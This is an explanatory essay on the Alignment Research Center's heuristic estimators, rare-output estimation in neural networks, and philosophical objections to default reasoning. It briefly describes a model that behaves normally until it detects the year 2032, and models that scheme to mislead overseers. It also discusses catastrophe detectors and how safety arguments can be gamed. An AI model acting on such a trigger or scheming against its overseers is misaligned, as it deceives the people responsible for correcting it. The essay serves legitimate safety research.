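Maria lacked facts about John that she could not have calculated. Someone who wants to know what a neural network does, by contrast, often has every relevant fact in a file on her computer but no practical way to work out what follows from them. Since 2022 a small group of researchers has tried to handle this kind of ignorance with defaults much like Pollock's.

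A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by weights fixed during training, adds them up and passes the total through a simple function. Once we specify how the inputs arise, for instance as independent draws from a bell curve, the weights determine the network's average output and how often it produces some particular output, perhaps once in a billion inputs. Calculating these numbers exactly usually takes far too long.

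The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. This requires no understanding of the network, but it gives almost no information about very rare outputs, since 65,000 runs will almost certainly miss something that happens once in a billion. A proof could put firm limits on the answer, but it has to rule out every possible exception, which is seldom feasible for a large network. A heuristic estimate is derived from the weights, as a proof is, but it assumes that quantities are independent until someone points out a connection, and then the estimate changes.

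### Two hidden units

Suppose two units in a network each receive a number from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each unit applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so its output averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. We want the average of the product of the two outputs.

If the two inputs are independent, the average product is 0.399 × 0.399, or about 0.159. If both units always receive the same number, the product is the square of one output, which averages 0.5. If one unit always receives the negative of what the other receives, one of the outputs is always zero, so the average product is zero. Someone who knows only how each unit behaves on its own can therefore prove only that the average product lies between 0 and 0.5.

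The heuristic estimate is 0.159 until we look at the weights. Suppose that the network has two independent standard normal inputs, *a* and *b*. The first unit receives *a*, and the second receives 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*. The second total is still standard normal, because 0.36 and 0.64 add up to 1, so each unit still averages 0.399. But both units depend on *a*, which gives their inputs a correlation of 0.6. This defeats the assumption of independence and also tells us how to replace it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, give a general formula for such cases. For two ReLU units whose inputs are jointly normal with correlation ρ, it makes the average product

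0.159 + 0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + …

With ρ at 0.6, the term 0.25ρ raises the estimate from 0.159 to 0.309. The next term raises it to 0.338, and the exact value is 0.339. Averaging over 10,000 random inputs would also usually come within 0.02 of the exact value, but it would not show that the shared input *a* caused the increase.

A partial correction can produce an impossible estimate. When the inputs are exact opposites, ρ is −1 and the true average is 0, but stopping after the 0.25ρ term gives −0.091. This is closer to the truth than the earlier estimate of 0.159, but the average can't be negative because neither output is ever negative.

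### An estimator that takes arguments

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on aligning future machine-learning systems with human interests, has built a research programme around this kind of reasoning. The programme began with *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which takes many of its examples from number theory. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we should expect about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N, and so infinitely many in all. Mathematicians have found several dependences between the two events, the most important being that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd. Together these raise the estimate by about 30 percent, but nobody has proved that there are infinitely many pairs.

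The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 also predicts infinitely many pairs with probability 1, which is badly wrong because one of any two neighboring numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the probability attached to such an estimate covers only chance, not the risk that somebody will notice a new dependence.

They wanted a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. A proof checker gives no answer until it receives a valid proof, whereas a heuristic estimator always gives one, even with no arguments. They proposed six conditions it should meet.

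| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a plain number is that number |
| Linearity | The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates |
| Respect for proofs | Given a suitable version of a proof that a quantity is not negative, the estimator never gives it a negative value |
| Irrelevant arguments | They leave the estimate unchanged |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging the arguments leaves the estimate unchanged |
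| Presumption of independence | The estimate of a product is the product of the estimates, unless the arguments give a reason to think the factors are related |

The conditions on irrelevant arguments and on independence are only informal, and the authors knew of no estimator that satisfied all six conditions. One simple candidate takes the midpoint of the tightest proven limits. For the two hidden units, it would give 0.25. But when nobody can prove anything about two claims, it gives probability 1/2 to each of the four combinations of true and false. These probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1, which violates linearity.

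The paper's best attempt at a method carries averages and correlations through a calculation step by step. In this method, an "argument" is a list of the correlations to track. When the method tracks only some correlations, it can give a negative average for the square of a number, much as the partial correction did for the two units.

Combining arguments is also difficult. One of their examples is a map of towns joined by one-way roads, each with a numerical weight. The weight of a round trip is the product of its roads' weights, and the task is to estimate the sum of these products over all round trips that visit every town once. A default estimate uses the average weight of all roads. It can be corrected using the roads that leave each town or those that arrive, and the two corrected estimates may disagree even about whether the total is positive. The researchers first applied both corrections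 as if they were independent. On many random maps the result was better than either correction alone, but when a few roads had enormous weights it was much worse than the default. They traced this to a dependence they had overlooked. Both corrections imagine picking roads at random, and picking the same road twice invalidates both at once. After they allowed for this, the combined estimate was typically better than either correction.

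### Nine high digits

Valid arguments can also move an estimate further from the true value. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) considers the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. With no further information, each digit should count as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the digit for 101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, which is further from the correct sum of 78. The estimator gives the correct sum once it has a proof for every digit.

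Suppose an advocate wants a high estimate and presents proofs only for the nine digits that are 5 or more. Those digits add up to 60, and the other eleven still count as 4.5 each, so the estimate rises to 109.5. An advocate who wants a low estimate can present proofs for only the other eleven and get 58.5. Both estimates are further from the true sum of 78 than the default was, although every proof is correct.

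A person who heard only about high digits might wonder why, but the Center would prefer an estimator that doesn't take the reason into account. The 2022 paper distinguishes inductive reasoning, which treats the known cases as evidence about the others, from deductive reasoning, which changes the estimate only by what the argument directly shows. An inductive reasoner who took the nine digits for a random sample would expect a total of about 133, which is even worse, but how the advocate chose the digits is at least relevant to her, as it isn't to a deductive estimator. The Center favors deductive estimators because it wants to know *why* a network behaves as it does, and a sample doesn't explain that.

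Christiano and colleagues accepted in 2022 that anyone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find some. They asked for a weaker protection, which is that if a heuristic argument is so convincing that a large revision would be surprising, it should be possible to state it in a form that keeps the estimate roughly steady whatever arguments are added. They also described cases where selective arguments keep an estimator from settling on a reasonable answer in any finite time.

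### Errors the estimator could foresee

The 2024 paper starts from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that an estimate was probably too low, it should already have raised that estimate. One version of the principle, iterated estimation, requires the estimator's current estimate to match its estimate of what it will output after it receives more arguments. Before it receives the proof about the square root of 101, it should therefore estimate that its next estimate will be 90, the same as its current one. A Bayesian is under a similar constraint, which Pollock's agent violated in the case of Ann, Ben and the driving register.

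A second version, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's errors be uncorrelated with any of its other estimates. If it tended to underestimate a network's output whenever its estimate for a certain unit was high, it could improve the output estimate by adding a fraction of the unit's estimate.

A program could satisfy either version without being any better at estimating, by recognizing questions about its own answers and handling them with a special rule. It is also hard to check whether a complicated program satisfies either version. These problems led to a more objective standard, accuracy. An accurate estimator's errors average to zero over a stated collection of problems and are uncorrelated with chosen predictors.

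This standard proved too demanding. The authors showed that, for the average product of several correlated normal variables, computing an accurate estimate of a simple linear form is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logical puzzle. They also met obstacles in a second problem. The Center's summary, *Research update towards a law of iterated expectations*, rejects accuracy as the way to make the principle precise and leaves open what should replace it. The result left the Center without a formal test for recognizing a good estimator, though it does not show that good estimators are impossible.

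### Rare words from small language models

Estimation methods can be tested without a general theory. Wu and Hilton tested several ways of estimating how often a language model would choose a given token (a word or piece of a word) as the next one in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish tokens or fragments of Python code. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. The methods under test were limited to roughly 65,536 runs, too few for most of the target tokens to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

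Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that make the target token more likely, then correct for sampling those inputs too often. If a method draws an input a thousand times as often as it would normally occur, a success on that input counts one thousandth as much. One method adjusts each position in the input separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs and can find combinations of tokens that jointly make the target token more likely.

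A third method presumed independence. It recorded the model's internal state just before the output for 65,536 inputs and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then paired every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, and counted how many of the resulting 4.3 billion or so artificial records would lead to the target token. A fourth method fitted a normal curve.

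The table gives each method's average loss after a fitted adjustment to its raw estimates. A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of about 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of about 6.7.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Presumption of independence | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
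| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The independence method beat the constant guess, which stands in for ordinary sampling, but on average it lost to both kinds of importance sampling. It beat both in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input, Spanish text in the one-layer model. With much more data, it improved for a while and then leveled off, still behind importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the independence assumption. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still closely related. For example, if X is a standard normal variable, X and X² are uncorrelated even though X determines X².

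Wu and Hilton still thought such methods worth pursuing, because importance sampling has to find an input that produces the rare output. That search would be hopeless for a model that computed a cryptographic hash, which deliberately scrambles its input. But we could easily estimate the probability of any particular output by treating the outputs as random.

The experiment was limited to tiny models, inputs whose tokens were independent of one another, and behavior that consisted of choosing one token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) criticizes both approaches. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no suitable input and returns zero. The independence method mostly overestimates, because extreme values in the models' internal states can remain related after the correlations are removed. The paper proposes a new way of scoring estimates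 and a method that approaches the rare event in stages. If one input in ten reaches the first stage, and one in ten of the inputs at each stage reaches the next, then one in a million reaches the sixth. Multiplying these fractions does not require assuming independence, because each applies only to inputs that have passed the previous stage.

### Wide networks with random weights

The talk *Low probability estimation* describes how the Center's researchers meanwhile turned to simpler networks. Wu and colleagues study networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. They estimate one such network's average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them.

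Their method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. It tracks the average of each unit, the correlations between pairs and, in its more detailed versions, relations among three or four units at a time. This works best in wide networks, where the correlation between two different units is usually on the order of one over the square root of the width, or about 1/16 in a layer of 256 units. For the pair of ReLU units above, such a correlation would make the term 0.25ρ about 0.016 and the next one only 0.0003, so dropping the later terms would add little error. A unit's relation to itself is strong, however, so it needs separate treatment. When the authors removed that treatment and one other correction, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

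They prove that for a fixed number of layers, a large enough width and a strict enough accuracy target, their method needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor equal to the width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256 and with the same amount of computation, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. They measure computation by counting arithmetic operations, and acknowledge that minor operations that hardly affect this count take up most of their current code's running time.

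The method did especially well on rare events. In one test, the authors estimated how often a number near the end of a network with four hidden layers would exceed 3, using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. The typical error was below 30 percent even for probabilities a hundred times smaller than one in 5,695. For probabilities that small, guessing zero would have been more accurate than estimating from 5,695 samples.

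This reverses the outcome of the 2024 comparison, but on a much easier problem. Random weights contain little structure for an assumption of independence to miss, and training adds structure. The researchers did use their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, which they suspect is because their guarantees cover only random networks. For trained networks, they suggest separating the structure that training has created from the randomness that remains, which would probably require a record of the training. They conjecture that, given such a record, reasoning from a network's weights can always match sampling. They call the conjecture bold, since it implies that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

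A person or program would also have to find the arguments. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes the hope of finding them the way training finds a network's weights, by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce a measure of error. Nobody would then have to decide by hand which facts an explanation may take for granted, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". A reader who commented on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, an overview of the programme, liked the direction but did not think any results yet justified making heuristic explanations the foundation of everything else. The results on random networks partly address that complaint. In *Returning to ARC*, the Center's executive director calls its agenda "an ambitious bet".

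The 2022 paper calls its subject "defeasible reasoning", and its presumption of independence is very close to the default that Pollock defended by counting subsets. But it does not cite him, and neither do the 2024 language-model study or the 2026 paper on random networks. Christiano and colleagues credit the principle to a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao, who used it to explain why number theorists believe conjectures they can't prove.

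## Which objections carry over to neural network estimates

This research leaves out Pollock's critics too. The 2022 paper cites none of them, and most of their arguments are older than heuristic estimators. We therefore have to infer whether those arguments count against estimates of neural networks, although the Center's researchers and their own critics have independently raised several of the same worries.

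Someone who doubts an estimate of a network's behavior can often run the network and see, whereas Bernard's doctor can't calculate whether he is ill. This difference affects almost every verdict on which objections carry over. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a logic circuit with three inputs, each of them 0 or 1. Treating all its parts as independent gives a probability of 30/64, or about 47 percent, that it outputs 1. Running it on all eight possible inputs gives the correct figure, 25 percent. Large networks have too many possible inputs to try them all, but a sample is enough to answer most questions about common events. The Alignment Research Center's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* gives about 10,000 as the number of runs needed to tell an average output of 0.49 from one of 0.50.

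This check mostly doesn't work for rare events. As Wu and Hilton point out, a sample of ordinary size can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. A network has to handle three billion random inputs without failing before we can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than one in a billion. If the failure is ten times rarer, we need ten times as many inputs.

Success with common events doesn't guarantee success with rare ones either. Christiano and colleagues imagine fifteen balls rolling without friction on a pool table, all starting in the left half. If we treat the balls as independent, the chance that most of them are on the left after twenty seconds is almost exactly 50 percent, which seems right. But the same calculation implies that the remaining bias toward the left shrinks exponentially with time, when it actually shrinks much more slowly. There is a small chance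 that all fifteen balls set off almost parallel to the center line, in which case they may stay on the left and never collide. This possibility has almost no effect on the 50 percent estimate, but after a long time it accounts for most of the bias.

### Which inputs, and which networks

Choosing a reference class is hardly a problem when someone has stipulated the input distribution. Wu and colleagues specify a normal distribution, so the network's weights determine its average output, and there is no competing class of inputs to consider.

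The network itself also belongs to classes. We could treat it as a typical network with random weights and average over all such networks, but Wu and colleagues warn against confusing that average with the particular network's average output, which is what they want. In their set-up, the final weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the average over all networks is zero, while a particular network's average output usually isn't. They use the actual weights, which corresponds to using the narrowest possible class, as Tom's insurer would if it had the data.

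The reference class problem returns when we ask how far to trust an estimate. Wu and colleagues prove that their method's error is small on average over random weights, so anyone who relies on this result for a particular network is making a direct inference from a class to one of its members. Christiano and colleagues raised this difficulty in 2022, noting that results about a particular random distribution of circuits don't obviously apply to any realistic circuit.

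In a toy example from the 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues, the quantity to estimate is 2u + 3v, where u and v are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the estimate is 3v. The errors average zero over the whole class of such expressions. But whenever u is 1.5, the estimate is 3 too low, and anyone can see the value of u by looking at the expression. For someone who has looked, the zero average error is no longer a reason to trust the estimate in this case.

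The Center's current goal has a similar limitation. *Competing with sampling* asks for an explanation of a network that would let an estimator do at least as well as sampling. An explanation could meet this goal trivially by containing the answer, so the post requires the estimator to do well on average over randomly chosen questions about the network. But people ask "Does it ever do something catastrophic?" because it is important, not at random, and an estimator that is accurate about typical questions might be badly wrong about that one.

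Most people who deploy a network care about inputs with a less tidy distribution than a normal one, such as the requests that customers will send next month. If an engineer already has a request, she can run the network on it and ignore the statistics. Otherwise she has the same problem as Flint's owner. The next request may be in Spanish, about chemistry and from a new customer, and the failure rate may differ across those classes. Her one advantage is that she may be able to generate requests that belong to all three classes and measure their failure rate, which Flint's owner can't do with brown dachshunds. If failures are rare, however, she will need an estimator even to find that rate.

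She also has to worry that the class will change. In *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Center gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If one test input in a billion happens to suggest this date, the failure rate is one in a billion during testing and close to 100 percent from January 2032. Both rates are correct for their class, but she could not have predicted the second from even a perfect estimate of the first.

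*Competing with sampling* describes a way to avoid choosing a reference class. Developers adjust the network to make catastrophes rarer while also adjusting the distribution of inputs to make them as likely as possible. This replaces a typical class with the worst one the search can find. It is a sensible response to the objection, but it is only as good as the search, and the post calls the scheme a starting point.

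Another proposal is to have a second network generate the inputs from random numbers, which makes the distribution a mathematical object like the first network. In the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one researcher objects that this only "passes the buck". Someone must have trained the generator on real data, and the engineer still doesn't know whether its inputs resemble next month's requests.

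### When two arguments disagree

Two valid arguments about the same network can support different estimates, as the two corrections for the map of one-way roads did. The man with tuberculosis posed the same problem, but there is more hope of solving it for networks. In the main method of Christiano and colleagues, an argument is a list of correlations, so someone with two lists can track everything on both. A doctor with two death rates can't combine them this way, because neither rate contains any information about people in both classes.

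Tracking both lists is not always enough. Suppose three quantities in a network, X, Y and Z, each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between X and Y is 0.9, as is the correlation between Y and Z, but nobody has computed the one between X and Z. If we presume it is zero, the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is −1.2, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. Given the two known correlations, the missing one must lie between 0.62 and 1.

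Someone with Kyburg's preference for intervals would therefore say only that the average square lies between 0.04 and 0.80. Christiano and colleagues think the right default is probably to set the missing correlation to 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which assumes that X and Z are related only through Y. The average square is then 0.42. Pollock's later treatment of Bernard similarly assumed that the two tests were related only through the disease. In a harder case, someone knows everything about any five of six variables but not how all six interact. Christiano and colleagues can define a similar best guess for this case, but they know no practical way to approximate it.

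The conflict matters little for common quantities, because we can measure them directly. For example, a thousand runs of the network would normally be enough to measure the correlation between X and Z to within about 0.02. The conflict matters more for rare events, such as X, Y and Z all exceeding 6 at once. Even if each is normally distributed, X alone exceeds 6 only about once in a billion inputs, so no ordinary sample can show which default is right. A small change in what we assume about such extreme values can also change the estimate by orders of magnitude.

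A 2026 reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a researcher who had returned to the Center, describes a change of plan that might reduce the problem. The Center used to imagine a separate argument for each quantity. It now hopes for one explanation of the whole network, with roughly as many parameters as the network, that would work for all typical questions. An advocate could then no longer pick arguments to suit the answer she wanted. Some parts of the explanation might still raise an estimate while others lowered it, so the estimator would still need a rule for combining them.

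### Learning what the weights already imply

Levi and Seidenfeld complained that Kyburg's probabilities change in ways that no prior could produce. Taken literally, this complaint doesn't apply to a network whose weights we know. The weights and the input distribution entail the exact average output. An ideal Bayesian who knew both would have given the correct value a probability of 1 from the start, so she could learn nothing more about it from an argument about correlations. Under Seidenfeld's distinction, a network's average output is an exact number that nobody has worked out yet.

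Bayesians could follow Garber and treat "these weights give an average above 0.3" as an unstructured sentence that a person may doubt. They could then apply conditionalization again, but the probability calculus would barely constrain how much to doubt the sentence, which is what the estimator's defaults are supposed to determine.

The part of the complaint that does carry over is that a person shouldn't be able to predict which way she will change her mind. This is the principle behind the 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues, and it is easy to violate by accident. In the series for the average product of two ReLU units, no term after 0.25ρ is negative for any correlation ρ. An estimator that always stops at 0.25ρ will therefore never be too high and will usually be too low, so anyone who knows the formula can predict that computing more terms will raise its answer.

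Somebody could bet against such an estimator and make money on average, as a Bayesian would expect. The bias is easy to correct once we notice it. In a layer of 256 units the next term is typically about 0.0003, so adding that much to every estimate removes most of the bias. Checking helps a great deal here, because we can compare thousands of estimates with exact answers and see whether the errors tend to go in the same direction. For rare events, though, there may be no exact answers to compare them with.

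Levi's objection therefore applies in a modified form, as a requirement on how estimates change when someone does more mathematics. The requirement is reasonable, and the theory of heuristic estimators lacks a precise statement of it. But a violation is not a sign of irrationality in the way Levi thought Kyburg's was, since a person halfway through a long multiplication also holds opinions that a perfect reasoner would not.

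### What training does to the default

The objection that a default conceals a prior applies most strongly. For random networks the prior is explicit, because Wu and colleagues state the distribution from which they draw the weights. Pollock had to treat the properties people ask about as if they had been picked at random, whereas these weights really are. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (an MLP is a plain layered network) compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The goal is to handle any trained network.

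Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce a measure of error, and it preserves whatever dependencies between units help to do so. Many of the dependencies in a trained network are therefore not coincidental.

Suppose two units are each active on one input in a thousand. By default, we expect both to be active on about one input in a million. But training may have made both units respond to the same feature of the input, so that they are always active together. Both are then active on one input in a thousand, which is a thousand times the default estimate.

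The fact that a network was trained is what Pollock calls an undercutting defeater. Because of it, we can no longer infer that certain units are nearly independent in this network from the fact that they are nearly independent in most arrangements of the weights. Discovering that two particular units respond to the same feature also undercuts this inference, and it supplies a better estimate.

Every network that people actually use has been trained, but this does not show that the default is defeated in every practical case, because many pairs of units in a trained network may still be close to independent. The middling results of the independence method on Wu and Hilton's small trained models suggest that training weakens the default without making it worthless. How much training weakens it in a large network is an open question.

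Training can also mislead an estimator without creating any structure for it to find. *Competing with sampling* considers a procedure that tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually large. If it tries a million settings, the highest average will typically be almost five standard deviations above the mean. No structure in the chosen weights explains this, because they were generated at random and selected only for their high average. An explanation can only state that the network is atypical, and the estimator has to accept this without verification.

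The Center's remedy is an explaining algorithm that monitors training and builds an explanation alongside the network. The algorithm could use roughly as much computation as the training itself, and the post calls doubling the computation "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". With this remedy, the Center largely concedes the Bayesian's point, because the estimator needs information about how the weights came about to determine what to expect from them, and that information serves the same function as a prior.

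Pollock's default had the awkward consequence that seeing a hundred red orchids gave no evidence about the color of the next one. The Alignment Research Center deliberately accepts a similar consequence. Suppose an argument gives an estimate of 0 for the average output of a network whose inputs are 20-digit strings of zeros and ones. Someone then runs the network on a hundred of the 1,048,576 possible inputs and gets 1 every time. The Center thinks a deductive estimator should answer 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because it has found no structural reason why the other inputs should resemble the ones it checked. Sampling would give an estimate of 1.

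Anyone who had to bet would go with the sample. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues likewise called a run of a thousand identical outputs far more convincing than a heuristic argument, because the run leaves no room for an overlooked consideration. They can fairly reply that they want the deductive estimate for its explanation. But then the estimate does not by itself determine what a person ought to believe. She also needs a rule for weighing it against a sample, and Pollock lacked the same rule when a survey contradicted his default.

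Some of the Center's critics have themselves described their worry in terms of priors. One participant in the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* compares training to Bayesian learning with a prior that favors simple hypotheses. Such a prior does not exclude scheming, in which a model behaves well to mislead its overseers. He can't see where the Center would get a prior under which its explanations reliably reveal scheming without effort being wasted on everything else.

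In the 2026 reply, the Center no longer intends to leave any purely computational fact unexplained. For instance, a chess network's weights and the rules of the game should explain how much its chances fall when it loses its queen. Only facts about the training data may go unexplained, and the simpler they are the better. "This model always behaves nicely" would be about as complicated as the model itself, so someone who prefers simple facts would not assume it without explanation. This is a better answer than the earlier plan allowed, but it relies on an openly adopted prior, and the critic could still ask whether that prior favors the right facts about the data.

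Making the prior explicit has its own difficulties. The 2024 accuracy standard did this by defining an estimator's accuracy over a stated distribution of problems. Christiano and colleagues tested it on the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. They fitted an estimator that met this standard, but it gave negative estimates for some matrices with only positive entries, whose permanents must be positive. The most natural alternative avoided that mistake but did not meet the standard.

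### Counting inputs instead of worlds

Defining how often a network produces some output doesn't require Pollock's assumptions about infinite sets of possible things. A circuit with 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible input combinations, and the probability that it outputs 1 is the share of those combinations for which it does. Inputs drawn from a normal distribution are continuous in theory, but a computer stores each number to a limited precision, so in practice the number of possible inputs is still finite. Doubts about possible worlds therefore don't apply to the quantity being estimated.

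Pollock's theory still doesn't explain what a neural network estimate means. Before anyone works out the sixth decimal digit of the square root of 101, it seems reasonable to give each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of one tenth. That probability can't be a proportion of possible worlds, because the digit is 5 in all of them, so Pollock's definition already gives 5 a probability of 1. Christiano and colleagues compare such estimates to a mathematician's subjective expectations. Someone who uses Pollock's defaults to reason about a network therefore has to give up his account of what the resulting probabilities mean, and Bayesians will ask whose expectations those probabilities represent.

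### Certifying a network as safe

Levi's objections to accepting what is highly probable don't apply while an estimator's output remains a number. An engineer who takes a failure rate of one in a billion and multiplies it by the cost of a failure hasn't accepted any claim about how the network will behave. She accepts one when she uses the number to declare the network safe. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* expresses the hope of verifying that a network won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations, and anyone who did so would be accepting that claim outright.

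The problem with the lottery ticket and with Tom's insurance then reappears. Suppose a network has a one-in-a-million chance of a failure that would cost $50 billion. The expected loss is $50,000, so a monitor that would prevent the failure is well worth $10,000. But an engineer who is certain the network won't fail has no reason to buy it. Levi's own rule makes this worse, because if she asks only whether the network will fail, she can use a boldness of 0.5 to rule out failure at any probability below 25 percent, whatever a failure would cost.

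As with the neighboring primes, these numbers also leave out the risk of a new argument. Christiano and colleagues give a subtler example, the equation a³ + b³ = c³. If we treat "is a cube" and "is the sum of two cubes" as independent properties of a number, the probability that some positive whole numbers solve the equation is 1, and we should expect about three solutions with numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which on this estimate had a probability of about 5 percent. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a certain algebraic formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Someone who notices this must lower the probability from 1 to 0.

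Most estimates change less when they are corrected. For fourth powers, the same reasoning starts with a 2.8 percent chance that a solution exists, and after several corrections the figure stays between 1.4 and 2.3 percent. But nothing in the estimate for cubes showed that it would collapse. A person who had accepted, in Levi's sense, that a solution exists would have had no reason to keep looking for the formula. The failed search for a solution at least gave her a hint that the estimate was wrong. There is no comparable search for a claim about failures that happen once in a trillion inputs.

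*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that a certifier might hope that every circuit that always outputs 1 has an argument making this plausible, and that most other circuits have no such argument. Suppose the same held for safety, so that every safe network had a convincing argument for its safety and only one unsafe network in a thousand had a misleading one. If half the networks that developers submit were unsafe, a network with a convincing argument would have only about a 0.1 percent chance of being unsafe.

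That calculation assumes that the submitted networks are a fair sample. If a developer keeps retraining an unsafe network until he finds a convincing argument for its safety, the certifier sees only the exceptional unsafe networks that have such arguments, and the argument is no evidence of safety. She would need to know how many networks the developer discarded, for the same reason that the estimator needed a record of training.

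Pollock's kind of acceptance suits a safety certificate better than Levi's does. A certificate could state the inputs it covers and the argument behind it, and lapse if someone defeated that argument. But Pollock's reasoning about lottery tickets still applies, so the certificate should not replace the failure rate when someone decides how much to spend on precautions.

### A thousand small risks

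Suppose a network can fail in a thousand independent ways, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The chance that none of these failures happens is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 9.5 percent. An inspector can accept that any given failure won't happen, with a probability of 0.9999. If she follows Pollock and rates a conclusion as highly as its weakest premise, she will be just as confident that none of them will happen. For a network this would be a serious mistake, and it is the strongest practical reason not to adopt his treatment of deduction along with his defaults.

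A heuristic estimator that satisfies the linearity condition avoids this mistake. Its estimate of the number of failures must equal the sum of its estimates for the separate failures, which here is 1,000 × 0.0001, or 0.1. The chance of at least one failure can't be higher than the expected number of failures, so if the separate estimates are correct, that chance is at most 10 percent, however the failures are related.

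The presumption of independence is therefore nearly harmless in this calculation. It gives 9.5 percent, which is close to the worst case, and dependence between the failures could hardly raise that figure, though it might lower it a great deal. But when a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong together, dependence could make it much more likely than the presumption implies. *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If we know that the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. About three million runs are enough to estimate the three separate rates, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸.

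If we have only presumed that the conditions are independent, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. We might detect a dependence that extreme in the three million runs, because the three conditions would repeatedly occur together. But if the true probability were one in a billion, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a billion, and we would have only about a 0.3 percent chance of seeing the catastrophe in those runs. People who build safeguards in layers, and count on them not to fail together, rely on this more dangerous calculation.

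A single overlooked dependence can also make all the estimates wrong at once. If it makes each of the thousand estimates too low by a factor of ten, the expected number of failures is 1 and the chance of at least one is about 63 percent. One of the Center's researchers, commenting on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, says the risk that small estimates get "lost in the noise" is one of the objections that worry him most.

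Repeated use has the same effect as a long list of failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* warns that using a model on a large scale can make improbable outputs eventually certain. If a model produces a harmful output once in a billion requests and receives a billion requests a day, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63 percent on the first day and 99.9 percent within a week. The belief that the next output will be harmless is well supported every time, but it doesn't show whether the model is fit for use.

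### Alarms that are usually false

Fitelson's objection applies to anything that detects rare misbehavior. The plan in *Competing with sampling* includes a "catastrophe detector", perhaps a group of AI models that investigate each output and decide whether it is catastrophic. Suppose one output in a million is catastrophic, and the detector misclassifies one in a thousand catastrophic outputs and one in a thousand harmless ones. Among a billion outputs, 1,000 are then catastrophic, and the detector flags 999 of them. It also flags 999,999 harmless outputs.

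About 99.9 percent of the flagged outputs are therefore harmless. By the statistical syllogism, the detector's flag is a strong reason to believe that an output is harmless, even though the flag raises the probability of a catastrophe almost a thousandfold. An engineer who asks only what she should believe about the output will ignore every flag. To see that she should investigate, she needs to know how much the flag raised that probability and how bad a catastrophe would be.

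The distinction also matters for the estimator, because the Center wants to estimate how often the detector would flag the network's outputs. In this example that rate is about one in a thousand, so even a perfect estimate of it would overstate the rate of catastrophes a thousandfold. Developers who trained the network to set off fewer alarms would mostly be teaching it to avoid harmless outputs that look dangerous. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* adds that estimates that are too high cause false alarms and misdirect auditors, while estimates that are too low miss real failures.

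A second detector with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. An output that both flag would then have about an even chance of being catastrophic. But if both detectors wrongly flag the same harmless outputs, the second flag adds almost no evidence. The presumption of independence is no safer here than it was for Bernard's two tests.

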